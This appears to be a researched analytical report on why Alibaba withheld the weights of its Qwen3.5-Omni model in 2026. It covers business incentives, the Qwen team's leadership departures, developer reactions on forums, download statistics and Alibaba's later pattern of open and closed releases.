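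Alibaba could take some encouragement from Zhipu's price increase. If customers kept buying at nearly twice the price, demand for hosted AI was strong enough for a supplier to charge more. But Zhipu had been publishing models for years, so its experience doesn't show that a company must withhold weights to raise prices.

### Can a company publish weights and still sell access?

Daniel Yue, who studies open-source business strategies at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks a company can both publish weights and sell access. He told the South China Morning Post that a model is only one layer of what an AI company sells, and that most companies combine open and closed parts. For instance, they can give away a model and charge for running it or for extra security.

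Kevin Xu, who runs a technology hedge fund and used to work at the software site GitHub, makes a similar argument about customers. He said most people don't want to install, update and debug an open-source version of anything. A company that publishes its weights therefore loses fewer customers than it might seem, because most of them would have paid someone to run the model anyway.

But customers don't have to pay the company that made the model. Another hosting firm can also handle installation, updates and debugging, and it has no training costs to recover. Xu explains why people will pay for hosting, but Alibaba needs them to pay Alibaba. Yue's answer addresses this better, because Alibaba can offer databases, storage and its own chips alongside the model, which a small hosting firm cannot. A large rival such as Tencent can offer most of these too.

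A licence can also protect some of the revenue. Alibaba's terms for some earlier Qwen models restricted commercial use or use by very large companies, and it tried a licence with revenue sharing later in 2026. The South China Morning Post therefore goes too far when it writes that open models have no intellectual property protection that would allow straightforward profits. Alibaba could have published Qwen3.5-Omni under terms that let people study the model or run it privately but stopped other firms from selling access. Revenue is therefore a better explanation for not using Apache 2.0 than for withholding the weights entirely. However, a restrictive licence is hard to enforce against a company that hosts the model quietly or in another country, and withholding the weights avoids that problem.

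Customers may also be wary of a model that only one company can supply. Fortune (2025) quotes a commentator named Pang, who warned that the owner of a proprietary model can raise its price or change how it performs, and that customers can't do much about it. Pang suggested that companies experiment with closed models, then switch to open ones to save money once they use AI at scale. If many did this, Alibaba would lose customers just as they became valuable. Withholding the weights stops customers from moving to a cheaper host of the same model, but those who anticipate this may choose another company's open model from the start.

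People inside AI companies disagree about this too. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports what technicians at Moonshot told its writer during a visit to China in May 2026. They said their research team preferred open models because of what openness let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones.

Alibaba's managers spoke more favourably of open models to investors that August. According to the summary in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, they said Alibaba earned similar gross margins on its own models and on other companies' models that it hosted. They also said that a thriving open-source ecosystem was good for their platform in the long run, and that for now most of the value in AI lay in chips and cloud infrastructure.

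If the margins were similar, Alibaba was not yet earning much of a premium on the models only it could sell, and exclusivity had not given it anything like the pricing power in the example above. It may have been keeping prices low to win customers and planning to raise them later. The average also covers both open and closed Qwen models, so it could hide a premium on the closed ones.

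## Did the Qwen team's departures and reorganisation cause the change?

Junyang Lin, the Qwen team's technical lead and its best-known advocate of open models, resigned from Alibaba 27 days before the launch of Qwen3.5-Omni. Other senior researchers left around the same time, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, took closer control of the company's AI work. The Decoder mentioned the upheaval in its launch report but didn't say it was why Alibaba withheld the weights. The upheaval probably explains less of that decision than the timing suggests.

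### Who left, and why

Lin joined Alibaba in 2019 and became head of the Qwen project in 2022, according to Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). In 2023, large Chinese technology companies were still debating whether to publish their models. Former members of Alibaba's model team credit Lin and another technical leader, Chang Zhou, with pushing the company to commit early to publishing its models, according to Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, translated from the Chinese technology site 36Kr.

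On 2 March 2026, the team published four small Qwen3.5 models. Lin resigned the next afternoon and announced it on X just after midnight: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." These details come from Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead*, which translates reports by the Chinese outlets 36Kr and LatePost.

Accounts differ on who left with Lin. Bowen Yu, who led post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant), resigned on 4 March. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* also lists Binyuan Hui, who led work on coding models, but Caixin reports that he had left in January. Hui posted "bye qwen, me too" after Lin's announcement, according to Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Qwen Core Team Resigns*, which could explain the confusion. Kaixin Li, who worked on Qwen3.5 and the vision models, also posted a farewell.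 The Decoder's launch report says the lead for those models left, but the 36Kr list that Willison (2026) translated in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* describes Li as a core contributor.

Lin most likely resigned because of a planned reorganisation. His team had handled nearly every stage of building text, image and code models, and had begun to run its own computing infrastructure. Tongyi Lab, the team's parent research unit at Alibaba Cloud, planned to divide the team by function and merge the parts with other groups in the lab. Lin would have managed less, and he had spent the previous year arguing for closer integration.

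Hao Zhou's arrival from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on Gemini, reportedly added to the tension. Willison understood that Alibaba had put a recruit from the Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but noted that this was unconfirmed. Cheng reports that Hao Zhou's role was still under discussion on 4 March. He later became head of post-training and still held that job in November, when Alibaba denied a rumour that he had left, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). Dayiheng Liu, who had been at Alibaba since 2021, eventually became head of Qwen. Lin may nevertheless have expected Hao Zhou to replace him.

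None of these accounts says that Lin resigned over open models. He has said little about his reasons and gave none in his post on X. Three days later he wrote in a farewell that this was all he could do for Qwen, according to a headline on DoNews' news page about him, *林俊旸*. 凤凰网's *今年最火90后* (2026) reports that he later told contacts he needed rest, and that he published an essay on AI agents on 26 March. In August he announced a start-up, Pragmatik Labs, according to 宋's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026). He does not seem to have commented publicly on the decision to withhold the Omni weights.

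### What executives told staff

Alibaba called a meeting of the whole lab for the afternoon of 4 March. Liu, who then led reinforcement learning, put the team's questions to Wu and other executives. They replied that they were expanding Qwen, not cutting it back, and Alibaba's chief people officer admitted that they had explained the changes badly. Some employees asked why outside start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while their own team was short of it. Jingren Zhou, who ran Tongyi Lab and was also Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, blamed "historical" factors. According to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?*, the chief people officer also said that Alibaba would not do whatever it took to bring Lin back.

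In a memo the next day, Wu accepted Lin's resignation and wrote that Alibaba would keep to its open-source strategy and spend more on AI research and hiring, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). The Decoder, citing The Information, reported a stronger promise, to "double down" on open source. Alibaba's existing strategy already included hosted-only models such as Qwen3-Max, so keeping to it did not rule out another hosted-only release. Anyone who had read that Alibaba would double down had more reason to feel misled when Qwen3.5-Omni appeared 25 days later.

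Wu also announced a Foundation Model Task Force to direct resources from across the company to its main AI models. The Standard's *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chiefs exit* names the task force's three coordinators as Wu, Jingren Zhou and Zeming Wu, the group's chief technology officer.

Eddie Wu's control grew over the following months. Within two weeks of Lin's exit, Alibaba formed a business group called ATH with Wu in charge, according to 钛媒体's *周靖人没走，但阿里AI的决策层正在慢性消耗*, an opinion column from June. In April, a database specialist replaced Jingren Zhou as cloud technology chief, but Zhou kept the model division. In June, Alibaba made Jingren Zhou chief scientist and merged the model division with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, a unit that reported directly to Wu. The columnist says Zhou's new title was higher but left him with less power.

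### Had Alibaba lost the people who defended publication?

Open models need support inside a company because the customers they lose are easier to identify than the ones they attract. A sales manager can name a customer who moved to a cheaper host, but it is much harder to name the start-up that will choose Alibaba Cloud in two years because its engineers learned to work with Qwen. Lin had the reputation to make that case to executives. After he and Yu left and Wu took control, perhaps nobody with enough influence remained to argue for publishing Omni's weights. The order of releases fits this explanation. The team's last models before Lin resigned were free to download, while the next two major ones, Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus, were available only as hosted services.

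But Alibaba had withheld models throughout Lin's time as technical lead. It released Qwen3-Max without weights almost six months before he resigned. It began withholding Omni models in December 2025, when it offered an update to Qwen3-Omni-Flash only as a hosted service. Lin may have argued against these decisions and lost, or he may have accepted that Alibaba would keep some models to sell. Either way, his departure can't fully explain why Alibaba withheld Qwen3.5-Omni.

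The author list of *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* is a poor guide to who favoured publication, because the paper presents both the models Alibaba published and the Flash versions it kept. The list names 38 core contributors, including Yu, Liu, Jingren Zhou and, in last place, Lin, and puts Hui among the other contributors. It was also compiled a little carelessly, since Liu and Jingren Zhou appear in both groups. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* credits the "Qwen Team" on its title page, as the older paper does. Matching names across the two papers could show how many people worked on both generations, but not who decided on release. Engineers who train a model don't necessarily have a say in whether the company publishes it, and someone who has left may still get credit for earlier work.

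Some supporters of open models also stayed. The June column describes Jingren Zhou as an important promoter of Alibaba's open-source approach. Liu had helped to publish more than 300 Qwen models, according to 凤凰网's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), a column about his first public appearance as Qwen's head. It is therefore more plausible that supporters of publication lost influence once Wu took control than that none were left. The June column notes that Jingren Zhou did not have a leading place in ATH, which supports this explanation.

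The team had almost certainly done most of the model's training before Lin left. Alibaba's API offers a version of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus dated 15 March, only 12 days after he resigned, which is far too little time for all the stages of training. The departures therefore had little effect on what the model could do. But they could still have affected the release, because Alibaba could decide whether to publish the weights as late as launch day. It could have been planning in February to release them and changed its mind in March.

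The date of that decision would nearly settle the question, but none of the reports on the resignation or the launch gives it. If Alibaba decided before 3 March, Lin's resignation could not have caused the decision, although a dispute over it might have contributed to his leaving.

The departures could also have stopped a release by disrupting the team's work, even if nobody at Alibaba had turned against open models. A team that has just lost its leaders may put off the extra work of preparing a model for outsiders. One investor told 36Kr that if the whole group left, Qwen could fall behind by six months to a year. The remaining staff were probably busy, but they still launched Qwen3.5-Omni within four weeks and published a long paper about it in April.

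After Lin left, Alibaba also resumed releasing open models, with a smaller Qwen3.6 model in April and its flagship in August. Under Lin, it had not released the weights of its earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max. In September, Liu said that Qwen would remain open. Alibaba would probably not have become more open with its flagship five months after Lin left if he had been the main obstacle to closing the models. His absence could still have affected one decision in March, while the team had no permanent leader.

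### Could one change of priorities explain both?

Alibaba may have begun to care more about revenue and less about its standing with developers. That shift could have led it to reorganise the team, prompting Lin to leave, and to withhold Omni. LatePost's reporting offers some support. It reported in the first week of March that, before Lin resigned, people inside Alibaba had questioned whether open models were reducing what the company could earn from its API, so nobody invented this concern afterwards to explain Omni.

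CnTechPost goes further and says the personnel changes came from weighing open models against revenue. It cites no source for this and may have relied on LatePost. Yangqing Jia, a former Alibaba executive, also suspected friction between open-source ideals and business priorities, but called this "pure speculation". Recode China AI suggests that Alibaba was no longer satisfied with the team's old targets, which may have been downloads and derivative models, and now wanted Qwen to help sell cloud services and win users for its app.

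Wan2.7-Image is better evidence that the cause lay outside Lin's team. Alibaba launched this hosted-only image generator in the same week as Qwen3.5-Omni, but the Wan group was separate from Qwen, and the Qwen team's earlier proposal to merge them had failed. Lin's resignation therefore probably doesn't explain why Alibaba withheld the weights of Wan2.7-Image. A company-wide emphasis on revenue could explain both closed models, and so could Wu's growing control, whatever Wu's reasons were.

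The new priority may also have been a stronger flagship. Some executives reportedly called Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product". Cheng puts the core Qwen team at slightly more than 100 people, while ByteDance's equivalent group had nearly 2,000. With a team that small, Alibaba could have reorganised it to improve the best model and given less attention to publishing the others. This fits Chujie Zheng's remark that the flagship always came first. But allowing for this possibility makes the shared-cause explanation harder to test, since almost any change at Alibaba that spring would fit one version of it.

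The link to Lin is the weakest part of this explanation. His reported objections concerned how researchers should work together and, less certainly, Hao Zhou's role. He could have objected to the reorganisation even if Alibaba had planned to publish every model it made. Alibaba may also have reorganised the team mainly for technical or managerial reasons, even if it wanted more revenue.

In that case, the resignation and the closed Omni model merely coincided. That would be unsurprising, because Alibaba launched Qwen models so often that almost any resignation would have come shortly before a launch, and it had been withholding some of the models for years. The only direct evidence for coincidence is that the reported reasons for Lin's exit had little to do with publication. A change of priorities behind both the reorganisation and the closed Omni model is somewhat more likely, given the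 closed Wan model and the doubts about API revenue, but nobody has reported an executive connecting those doubts to both.

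## How did developers and the open-model community react?

The first reactions to Qwen3.5-Omni were mild, and several people assumed the weights would follow. Adina Yakup of Hugging Face noted that Alibaba had not released them "yet?", and another commentator, Bo Wang, hoped the company would open-source the model. On Product Hunt, a site where people vote on new products, the comment introducing the model described it as "not open-sourced yet". The same person wanted Alibaba to add it to the Coding Plan, its paid subscription for programmers.

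The launch of Qwen3.5-Omni drew little attention on Product Hunt. hunted.space, which tracks the site, recorded 141 upvotes and two comments. Three days later, Qwen3.6-Plus drew 462 points and 164 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Many of those comments were about the missing weights. Although they concern a different model, they are the fullest record of how people who cared about open Qwen models reacted to that week's news.

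These threads are good evidence of what people argued, but not of how many agreed, because the commenters are not a representative sample. People who run models at home are probably more likely than most to join such a thread, while companies content to pay for an API have little reason to post. A few people also write many of the comments. The user zozbot234, for example, wrote at least nine of those on Qwen3.6-Plus.

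### Losing an open speech and video model

The clearest account of why an open Omni model mattered comes from a Hacker News thread in December 2025, when Alibaba updated Qwen3-Omni-Flash without publishing the new weights. In the thread, preserved on a mirror site called frontpage, a user named gardnr wrote that the model was a big deal because there weren't many open omnimodal models. The user planned to let people talk to an application instead of using a keyboard and monitor, and to leave the harder work to other software. Then gardnr looked for the weights on Hugging Face and ModelScope and couldn't find them.

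Willison (2025) had made the same point about scarcity in April, writing that open models that handled more than text and images were "still very rare". Someone who lost access to one open text model could choose from dozens of others, but there were far fewer alternatives for speech and video.

Part of the frustration in December was about software, though. According to the user red2awn, neither vLLM nor SGLang, a similar program, supported all of Qwen3-Omni. A third program, Transformers, did, but ran it extremely slowly. AndreSlavescu had extended vLLM to make the speech component work and offered the result free on a hosted platform, but had not published the code. Many people therefore already used the open model on somebody else's server or not at all, which limits how much they lost in March. It also suggests that the low download figures Alibaba Cloud cited were partly due to how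 hard the model was to run.

The usual reply to disappointed users was that they still had everything Alibaba had already published. In the Qwen3.6-Plus thread, zozbot234 wrote that "we haven't really lost anything". This is a good answer for text, since Alibaba had published a 397-billion-parameter model only weeks earlier, but a weaker one for speech, where the newest open model was six months old and recognised about a quarter as many languages as its successor. The same user also wrongly believed that Omni models "were always closed", which would make the decision seem less upsetting.

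Others found the disappointment naive. The user jstummbillig argued that companies publish models to recruit staff and attract attention when they have nothing good enough to sell, not because they believe in sharing knowledge. Gracana answered that people can understand the plan and still be frustrated when it happens.

### Waiting for the weights

Expecting a later release was reasonable, because companies often announce a model before they upload it. The user coder543 said so in December about Qwen3-Omni-Flash, but was wrong in that case. In April, Zetaphor theorized that Alibaba wanted to win customers among people running AI agents first, and would publish an open version of Qwen3.6-Plus afterwards.

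The sceptics pointed to Alibaba's promise of "smaller-scale variants" of Qwen3.6, and zozbot234 asked whether these would include anything of around 300 billion parameters. Chujie Zheng, the Qwen researcher who had called small models less urgent, then ran a poll on X about which sizes of Qwen3.6 people wanted. The poll left out the largest size, which many people took as a hint.

Both camps were partly right. Alibaba published Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 16 April, keeping its promise about the main series, but it had made no such promise about Omni. In that day's thread on frontpage, the user bertili called it a relief to see open weights after Junyang Lin and others had left. The user guitcastro still wanted the weights of Qwen-Image 2.0, an image generator.

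Alibaba's video models gave Omni users a better idea of what to expect. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes how Alibaba published Wan 2.1 and 2.2 under Apache 2.0 and then offered Wan 2.5 only through its API. More than 100 developers upvoted a GitHub request for the Wan 2.5 weights, but Alibaba kept them closed and did the same with Wan 2.6 and 2.7. People were still modifying and compressing the older open versions on Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models.

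The Wan case is also relevant to Alibaba Cloud's explanation for Omni. According to Jordamøn, people had downloaded the two open Wan models more than 30 million times in total. If Alibaba closed that line despite its popularity, it might have closed Omni even with many more downloads. Jordamøn incorrectly names Qwen3-Max in September 2025 as the first major Qwen model without open weights. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of earlier Max models.

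### Dependence on one supplier

Virtual Uncle's *Alibaba Just Killed the Thing That Made Qwen Matter*, a post on a personal blog, is the most alarmed response to the Omni launch. It claims that 290,000 developers and the makers of 113,000 derivative models "lost the foundation their stack was built on". This is false because Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so anyone who had built on Qwen3-Omni could keep using it, modifying it and selling the result. The post also says that every earlier Qwen model was open.

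The stronger worry is about moving to the next model. A company with a voice product built on Qwen3-Omni could keep using that model forever, but to get the new model's languages it would have to become Alibaba's customer and accept any changes Alibaba made to the price or the model.

The user thraxil said Google was retiring Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap hosted model that thraxil's company used for simple tasks. According to thraxil, the replacements were slower, cost at least 2.5 times as much and did the job no better. Another user, toofy, said this was why more and more people were running open models locally. The user jimbokun added that testing a replacement is hard because nobody knows for certain which of the old model's behaviors their system relied on.

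Aurornis, who wrote the first comment in the Qwen3.6-Plus thread, thought that most buyers of cheap AI have no brand loyalty and change providers overnight when somebody releases a slightly better model. That may be true of a program that sorts customer feedback, where one text model does about as well as another. A voice assistant is harder to switch to another model, since its users will notice if it sounds different or starts interrupting them.

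Some users objected to relying on Alibaba in particular. The user daft_pink liked running Qwen locally because it kept clients' data private, but trusted Google, OpenAI and Anthropic more than Alibaba as hosts. Another, echelon, had supported Chinese models only because they were open, and would rather pay American companies than use a closed model from "a geopolitical rival". Zetaphor replied that Qwen was not the only Chinese lab and that the others were still publishing.

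Not everyone outside China felt this way. The user cmrdporcupine, a Canadian, was more worried about depending on American companies and was willing to accept a closed Chinese model if charging for it made it competitive. Published weights would have satisfied both sides, because who made a model matters much less if you can run it on your own machine.

### Accepting that Alibaba has to earn money

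Many commenters were not surprised. Several pointed out that Alibaba had long kept its Max models closed, and the user coldtea remarked that the company still had a business to run. According to Aurornis, the small open models had been advertisements from the start, and the people who were angry had mistaken them for generosity. One commenter thought it foolish to expect companies to keep spending millions on something they give away.

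The user dietr1ch suggested a compromise. Alibaba could set a revenue target for each model and publish the weights once the model reached it, much as a private company might build a toll road and hand it over to the public after making its profit. API customers would then help fund the next open model. The idea has some appeal for AI because a model loses most of its commercial value within a year or so.

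By contrast, try-working argued that Chinese labs had to keep publishing open models because they are bad at marketing and direct sales. Developers hear about the labs through these models, then buy access through other companies' platforms. try-working gave the example of Z.ai, saying its own subscription was almost impossible to sign up for. The argument is fair for a start-up but applies less well to Alibaba, whose cloud business has plenty of salespeople.

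Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and studies how people use open models, had discussed in the 2025 essay *On China's open source AI trajectory* whether China would keep releasing them. Lambert wrote that the safe assumption had been that it would, since its government had adopted open models as a national strategy after they had won influence abroad. Lambert also found Chinese companies proud of their open work and sensitive to how outsiders saw it. But Lambert allowed that China could change course, and treated the decision as largely the government's.

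In April 2026, ChinaTalk doubted that the government would do much about the closures, because the government was far more interested in hardware. The newsletter still expected some Chinese companies to publish models slightly behind the country's best, because an open model gets more attention than a closed one nobody wants to pay for. A commenter on the article agreed about the direction but thought the change would take years. The commenter called it the "first blip" in a slow move towards a mix of open and closed models, during which China might keep publishing far more than the United States.

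This last view fits Alibaba's behaviour better than the angrier posts do, and anyone who had followed Qwen since 2024 could have reached it. But it is little comfort to developers who need one of the models Alibaba keeps closed.

### What developers could download instead

The obvious substitute was still Qwen3-Omni (30B, Apache 2.0), which is fast but speaks fewer languages than its successor. *Qwen3-Omni*, an unofficial guide on qwen-ai.pages.dev, gives its audio delay as 234 milliseconds, about the same as Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash and a little over half that of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Approaching that speed locally would have required software that supported the model properly. vLLM's developers had started a separate project for omnimodal models by December 2025.

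People with smaller machines could use Qwen2.5-Omni, whose 7B version is also under Apache 2.0, but it is much more limited. *Better Multimodal Performance With Open Weights* gives its maximum input as three minutes of audio or 40 seconds of video per file, which is too short for a meeting.

Other companies were publishing models that could do parts of what Qwen3.5-Omni did. Mistral, a French AI company, released Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model with 4 billion parameters, on 26 March, four days before the Omni launch, according to Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026). Posts collected in home.social's *#opensourceai* describe Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni as understanding images, sound and text. A developer could use Nvidia's model to interpret speech and Mistral's to generate the spoken reply. Nvidia's model would detect a caller's tone of voice, but Mistral's would receive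 only the written answer, so it could not easily match that tone.

More open models were available by the summer. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) listed 15 notable releases between 16 June and 14 July, ranging from a streaming voice model with 556 million parameters to an omnimodal mixture-of-experts model with 952 billion. Even compressed to 4 bits, the larger model would need about 476GB of memory, more than twice what Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus would probably have needed. A well-funded laboratory that wanted a big open omnimodal model therefore waited less than four months. Neither model was a straightforward upgrade for developers running Qwen3-Omni on one or two graphics cards.

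### Did people stop downloading Qwen?

Downloads of the Qwen family as a whole show no sign that developers abandoned it. But the figures from before and after March come from different counts, so comparing them directly exaggerates the growth.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the best figures for the period before the launch. It covers about 1,500 open models that produce text, and excludes image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. It counted 87.5 million downloads of Qwen models from Hugging Face in December 2025 and 153.6 million in February 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5. The cumulative total by March was 942.1 million, about twice that of Meta's Llama. Early in 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that overtaking Qwen in adoption that year "looks impossible overall".

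Hugging Face reported on 14 August that Qwen models had been downloaded about 2.045 billion times from its site so far in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). The newspaper also reports more than 3 billion downloads across all platforms, including ModelScope, since Alibaba began publishing Qwen.

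| Downloads of Qwen | Period | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153.6 million | February 2026 | Text-producing models, Hugging Face only | Lambert and Brand |
| 942.1 million | Cumulative to March 2026 | Text-producing models, Hugging Face only | Lambert and Brand |
| 2.045 billion | January to mid-August 2026 | Qwen models, Hugging Face only | China Daily |
| Over 3 billion | Cumulative to August 2026 | Qwen models, all platforms | China Daily |

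Reports disagree about the figure of 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says that Qwen accumulated them in the past six months. That would require roughly a billion or more downloads from other platforms in half a year, in addition to all those from Hugging Face, so China Daily's reading is more likely.

Hugging Face's figure of 2.045 billion downloads in seven and a half months averages about 270 million a month. Some of the apparent large increase since February is probably real, but the figure seems to cover all Qwen models, including the embedding models that Lambert and Brand excluded. Small models of that kind can have enormous download counts. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, programs downloaded one old embedding model from outside the Qwen family 1.55 billion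 times in seven months, though only 5,156 people had liked it.

Even a consistent download count could not isolate the effect of withholding Qwen3.5-Omni, because large models account for very little of the total. The closest comparison for Plus is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is probably about the same size. Lambert and Brand found that 30 days after release, it had about ten times as many downloads as the tenth-most-downloaded model of similar size had at the same age. Yet by 23 May, a little over three months after release, it had only 3.8 million downloads. Even if Qwen's monthly total had stayed at February's level, that would have been less than 1% of the family's downloads over the period.

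If Alibaba had published Plus and it had been downloaded as often as the 397B model, nobody could have seen the difference in total downloads. Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that reads images, alone had 206.8 million downloads by the same date, over 50 times as many as the 397B model. Alibaba also released other open models during these months, including a flagship in August, and each added downloads unrelated to Omni.

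Old models also make download counts a less reliable measure of developers' reaction. The AI Wire reports that none of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face came out in 2026, and that 13 of them date from 2022. If a company's engineers decided never to rely on Alibaba again because of Qwen3.5-Omni, their software would keep automatically downloading an older Qwen model until somebody replaced it.

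Derivative models are a somewhat better guide, because making one involves a fresh decision to use Qwen. According to the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, developers added roughly 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. The site held 151,448 in total, including those from earlier years. If the closed releases in March and April had driven away a large share of these developers, the rate should have fallen well below that range. But the count includes many compressed copies of existing models, which take much less commitment than building a product. More than 28,000 are conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers.

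People who wanted an open speech model are also a small part of this group. Several hundred could have moved to Nvidia's or Mistral's models that spring without noticeably changing Qwen's daily figure. Detecting such a shift would take a monthly count of new derivatives of speech and omnimodal models alone, to see whether developers moved from Qwen's models to other companies' after March.

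## Did withholding weights become Alibaba's rule?

After March 2026, Alibaba mostly withheld the weights of its largest models but kept publishing models of around 30 billion parameters. In August it published a flagship about six times the probable size of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, but three months later it withheld the next flagship. It doesn't seem to have published an Omni model of any size in that period.

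### The releases after Qwen3.5-Omni

The table covers the main models from the week of the Omni launch to early December.

| Date (2026) | Model | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 March | Wan2.7-Image | No |
| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | No |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes |
| About 20 April | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | No |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | Yes |
| Probably late May | Qwen3.7-Max | No |
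| 3 August | Qwen3.8-Max | Text-only version, 12 August |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | Yes |
| August | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Yes |
| Early September | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | Apparently not |
| 18 September | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | No |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | No |
| By 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Yes |

Qwen's dated list of open releases covers the Qwen3.6 models and the two main Qwen3.8 models. Some of the hosted models are harder to date. Jordamøn puts the image generator slightly before Qwen3.5-Omni. The date of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview comes from the Hacker News thread *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview*. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists a version of Qwen3.7-Max dated 17 May. The model may have gone on sale a little after then, because Alibaba dated a version of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus 15 days before its launch.

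Alibaba did retreat from releasing the weights of large models in the spring. Qwen's list has only two Qwen3.6 models, with 35 and 27 billion parameters, so Qwen3.5-397B-A17B remained the largest open Qwen model for almost six months after its release in February. Some people had taken Chujie Zheng's poll as a hint that no large Qwen3.6 model was coming, and they were right.

Developers who wanted a small text model did much better. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in August, while Qwen3.7-Max, the flagship whose weights Alibaba had withheld in the spring, scored 47, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. (Qwen3.7-Max had scored 56.6 at its launch, but on an earlier version of the index with different tests.) At 4 bits, the 27B model's weights take about 14GB, which fits on a gaming card. So within about three months, a model that people could run at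 home had overtaken the best one Alibaba was selling in May. If that keeps happening, exclusive control over a text model can't be worth much for long. The same didn't happen with speech, because Alibaba released no newer open Omni model that could catch up with Qwen3.5-Omni.

### Was Qwen4-Max the first closed flagship?

*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships". A reader would conclude that Alibaba had published the weights of those earlier models and was now withholding a flagship's weights for the first time.

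Withholding weights did not, for the most part, become Alibaba's rule. Alibaba had withheld every Max model from 2024 up to Qwen3.7-Max, but it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August. Qwen wrote then that it was bringing a Max-class model to open release "for the first time". *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, traces the division between open and closed models back further, to Qwen's description of its first generation, which distinguished a large open model, Qwen-72B, from a large closed one.

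Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the immediate predecessor of Qwen4-Max, and of models such as Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was briefly its flagship. But Qwen3.8-Max was the exception in the Max line, and Alibaba went back to withholding weights with Qwen4-Max.

Size doesn't explain why it did so. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as the model Alibaba had published three months before. A wish to keep the design secret doesn't explain it well either, because Alibaba had already published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes as a preview of the Qwen4 architecture. Alibaba released it early so that developers could prepare for the full family. (Its usual description, 125 billion parameters, covers only the main model. A table of short token sequences adds 51 billion more, so running it can take more memory than that number suggests.)

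Stan also reports that Alibaba did more safety work on Qwen4-Max, removing training data that would have improved its skill at cyberattacks and adding training to reduce the risk of people using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These measures make a model safer to publish, so they are a weak reason for keeping this one closed.

Less than three weeks later, Alibaba released the weights of a small model from the same generation. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model accepts text, images and video, has a context window of more than a million tokens and is licensed under Apache 2.0. TechNode doesn't list sound among the inputs, so the model is no substitute for Qwen3.5-Omni.

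### The promise of July and the weights of August

Alibaba announced its one open flagship before launching it. On 19 July, about two months after it had withheld Qwen3.7-Max, the company said that Qwen3.8 would be open, according to The Strategist. It previewed the model that month at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 3 August, Alibaba (2026) put Qwen3.8-Max on sale through its API and scheduled the weights for "next week". (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the launch to 2 August, probably because it was still Sunday in America.)

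The company kept this promise. ModelScope announced the weights late on 12 August, according to *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news site. 华尔街见闻 and others give the date as 13 August.

Alibaba published a more limited model than the one it was selling. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max accepts images and video, can answer without reasoning at length first, and comes with built-in tools. The downloadable version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, handles only text and always reasons before it answers. Qwen gives the downloadable version's normal context window as 262,144 tokens and says developers can extend it to 1,010,000, so *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* is a little too harsh when it adds that the download lacks the million-token window.

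Alibaba chose to leave image input out of the version of Qwen3.8-Max it published. It had trained the model on text and images together from the start, and it kept image input in the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which it published two days later. The company therefore released the weights of its best text model but reserved that model's image input for paying customers. It had taken a similar but stricter approach with Qwen3.5-Omni, whose weights it withheld.

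Paying customers soon had a better text model as well. In early September, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max-0902, which it had trained further for coding and office work. The model's score in a ranking of front-end programming rose by 22 points, to first place. TechNode mentions only Qwen's own services and API as ways to use it. If Alibaba never published the weights of that version, the open flagship was out of date within a month. The open Qwen3-Omni had also fallen out of date when Alibaba updated Qwen3-Omni-Flash in December 2025.

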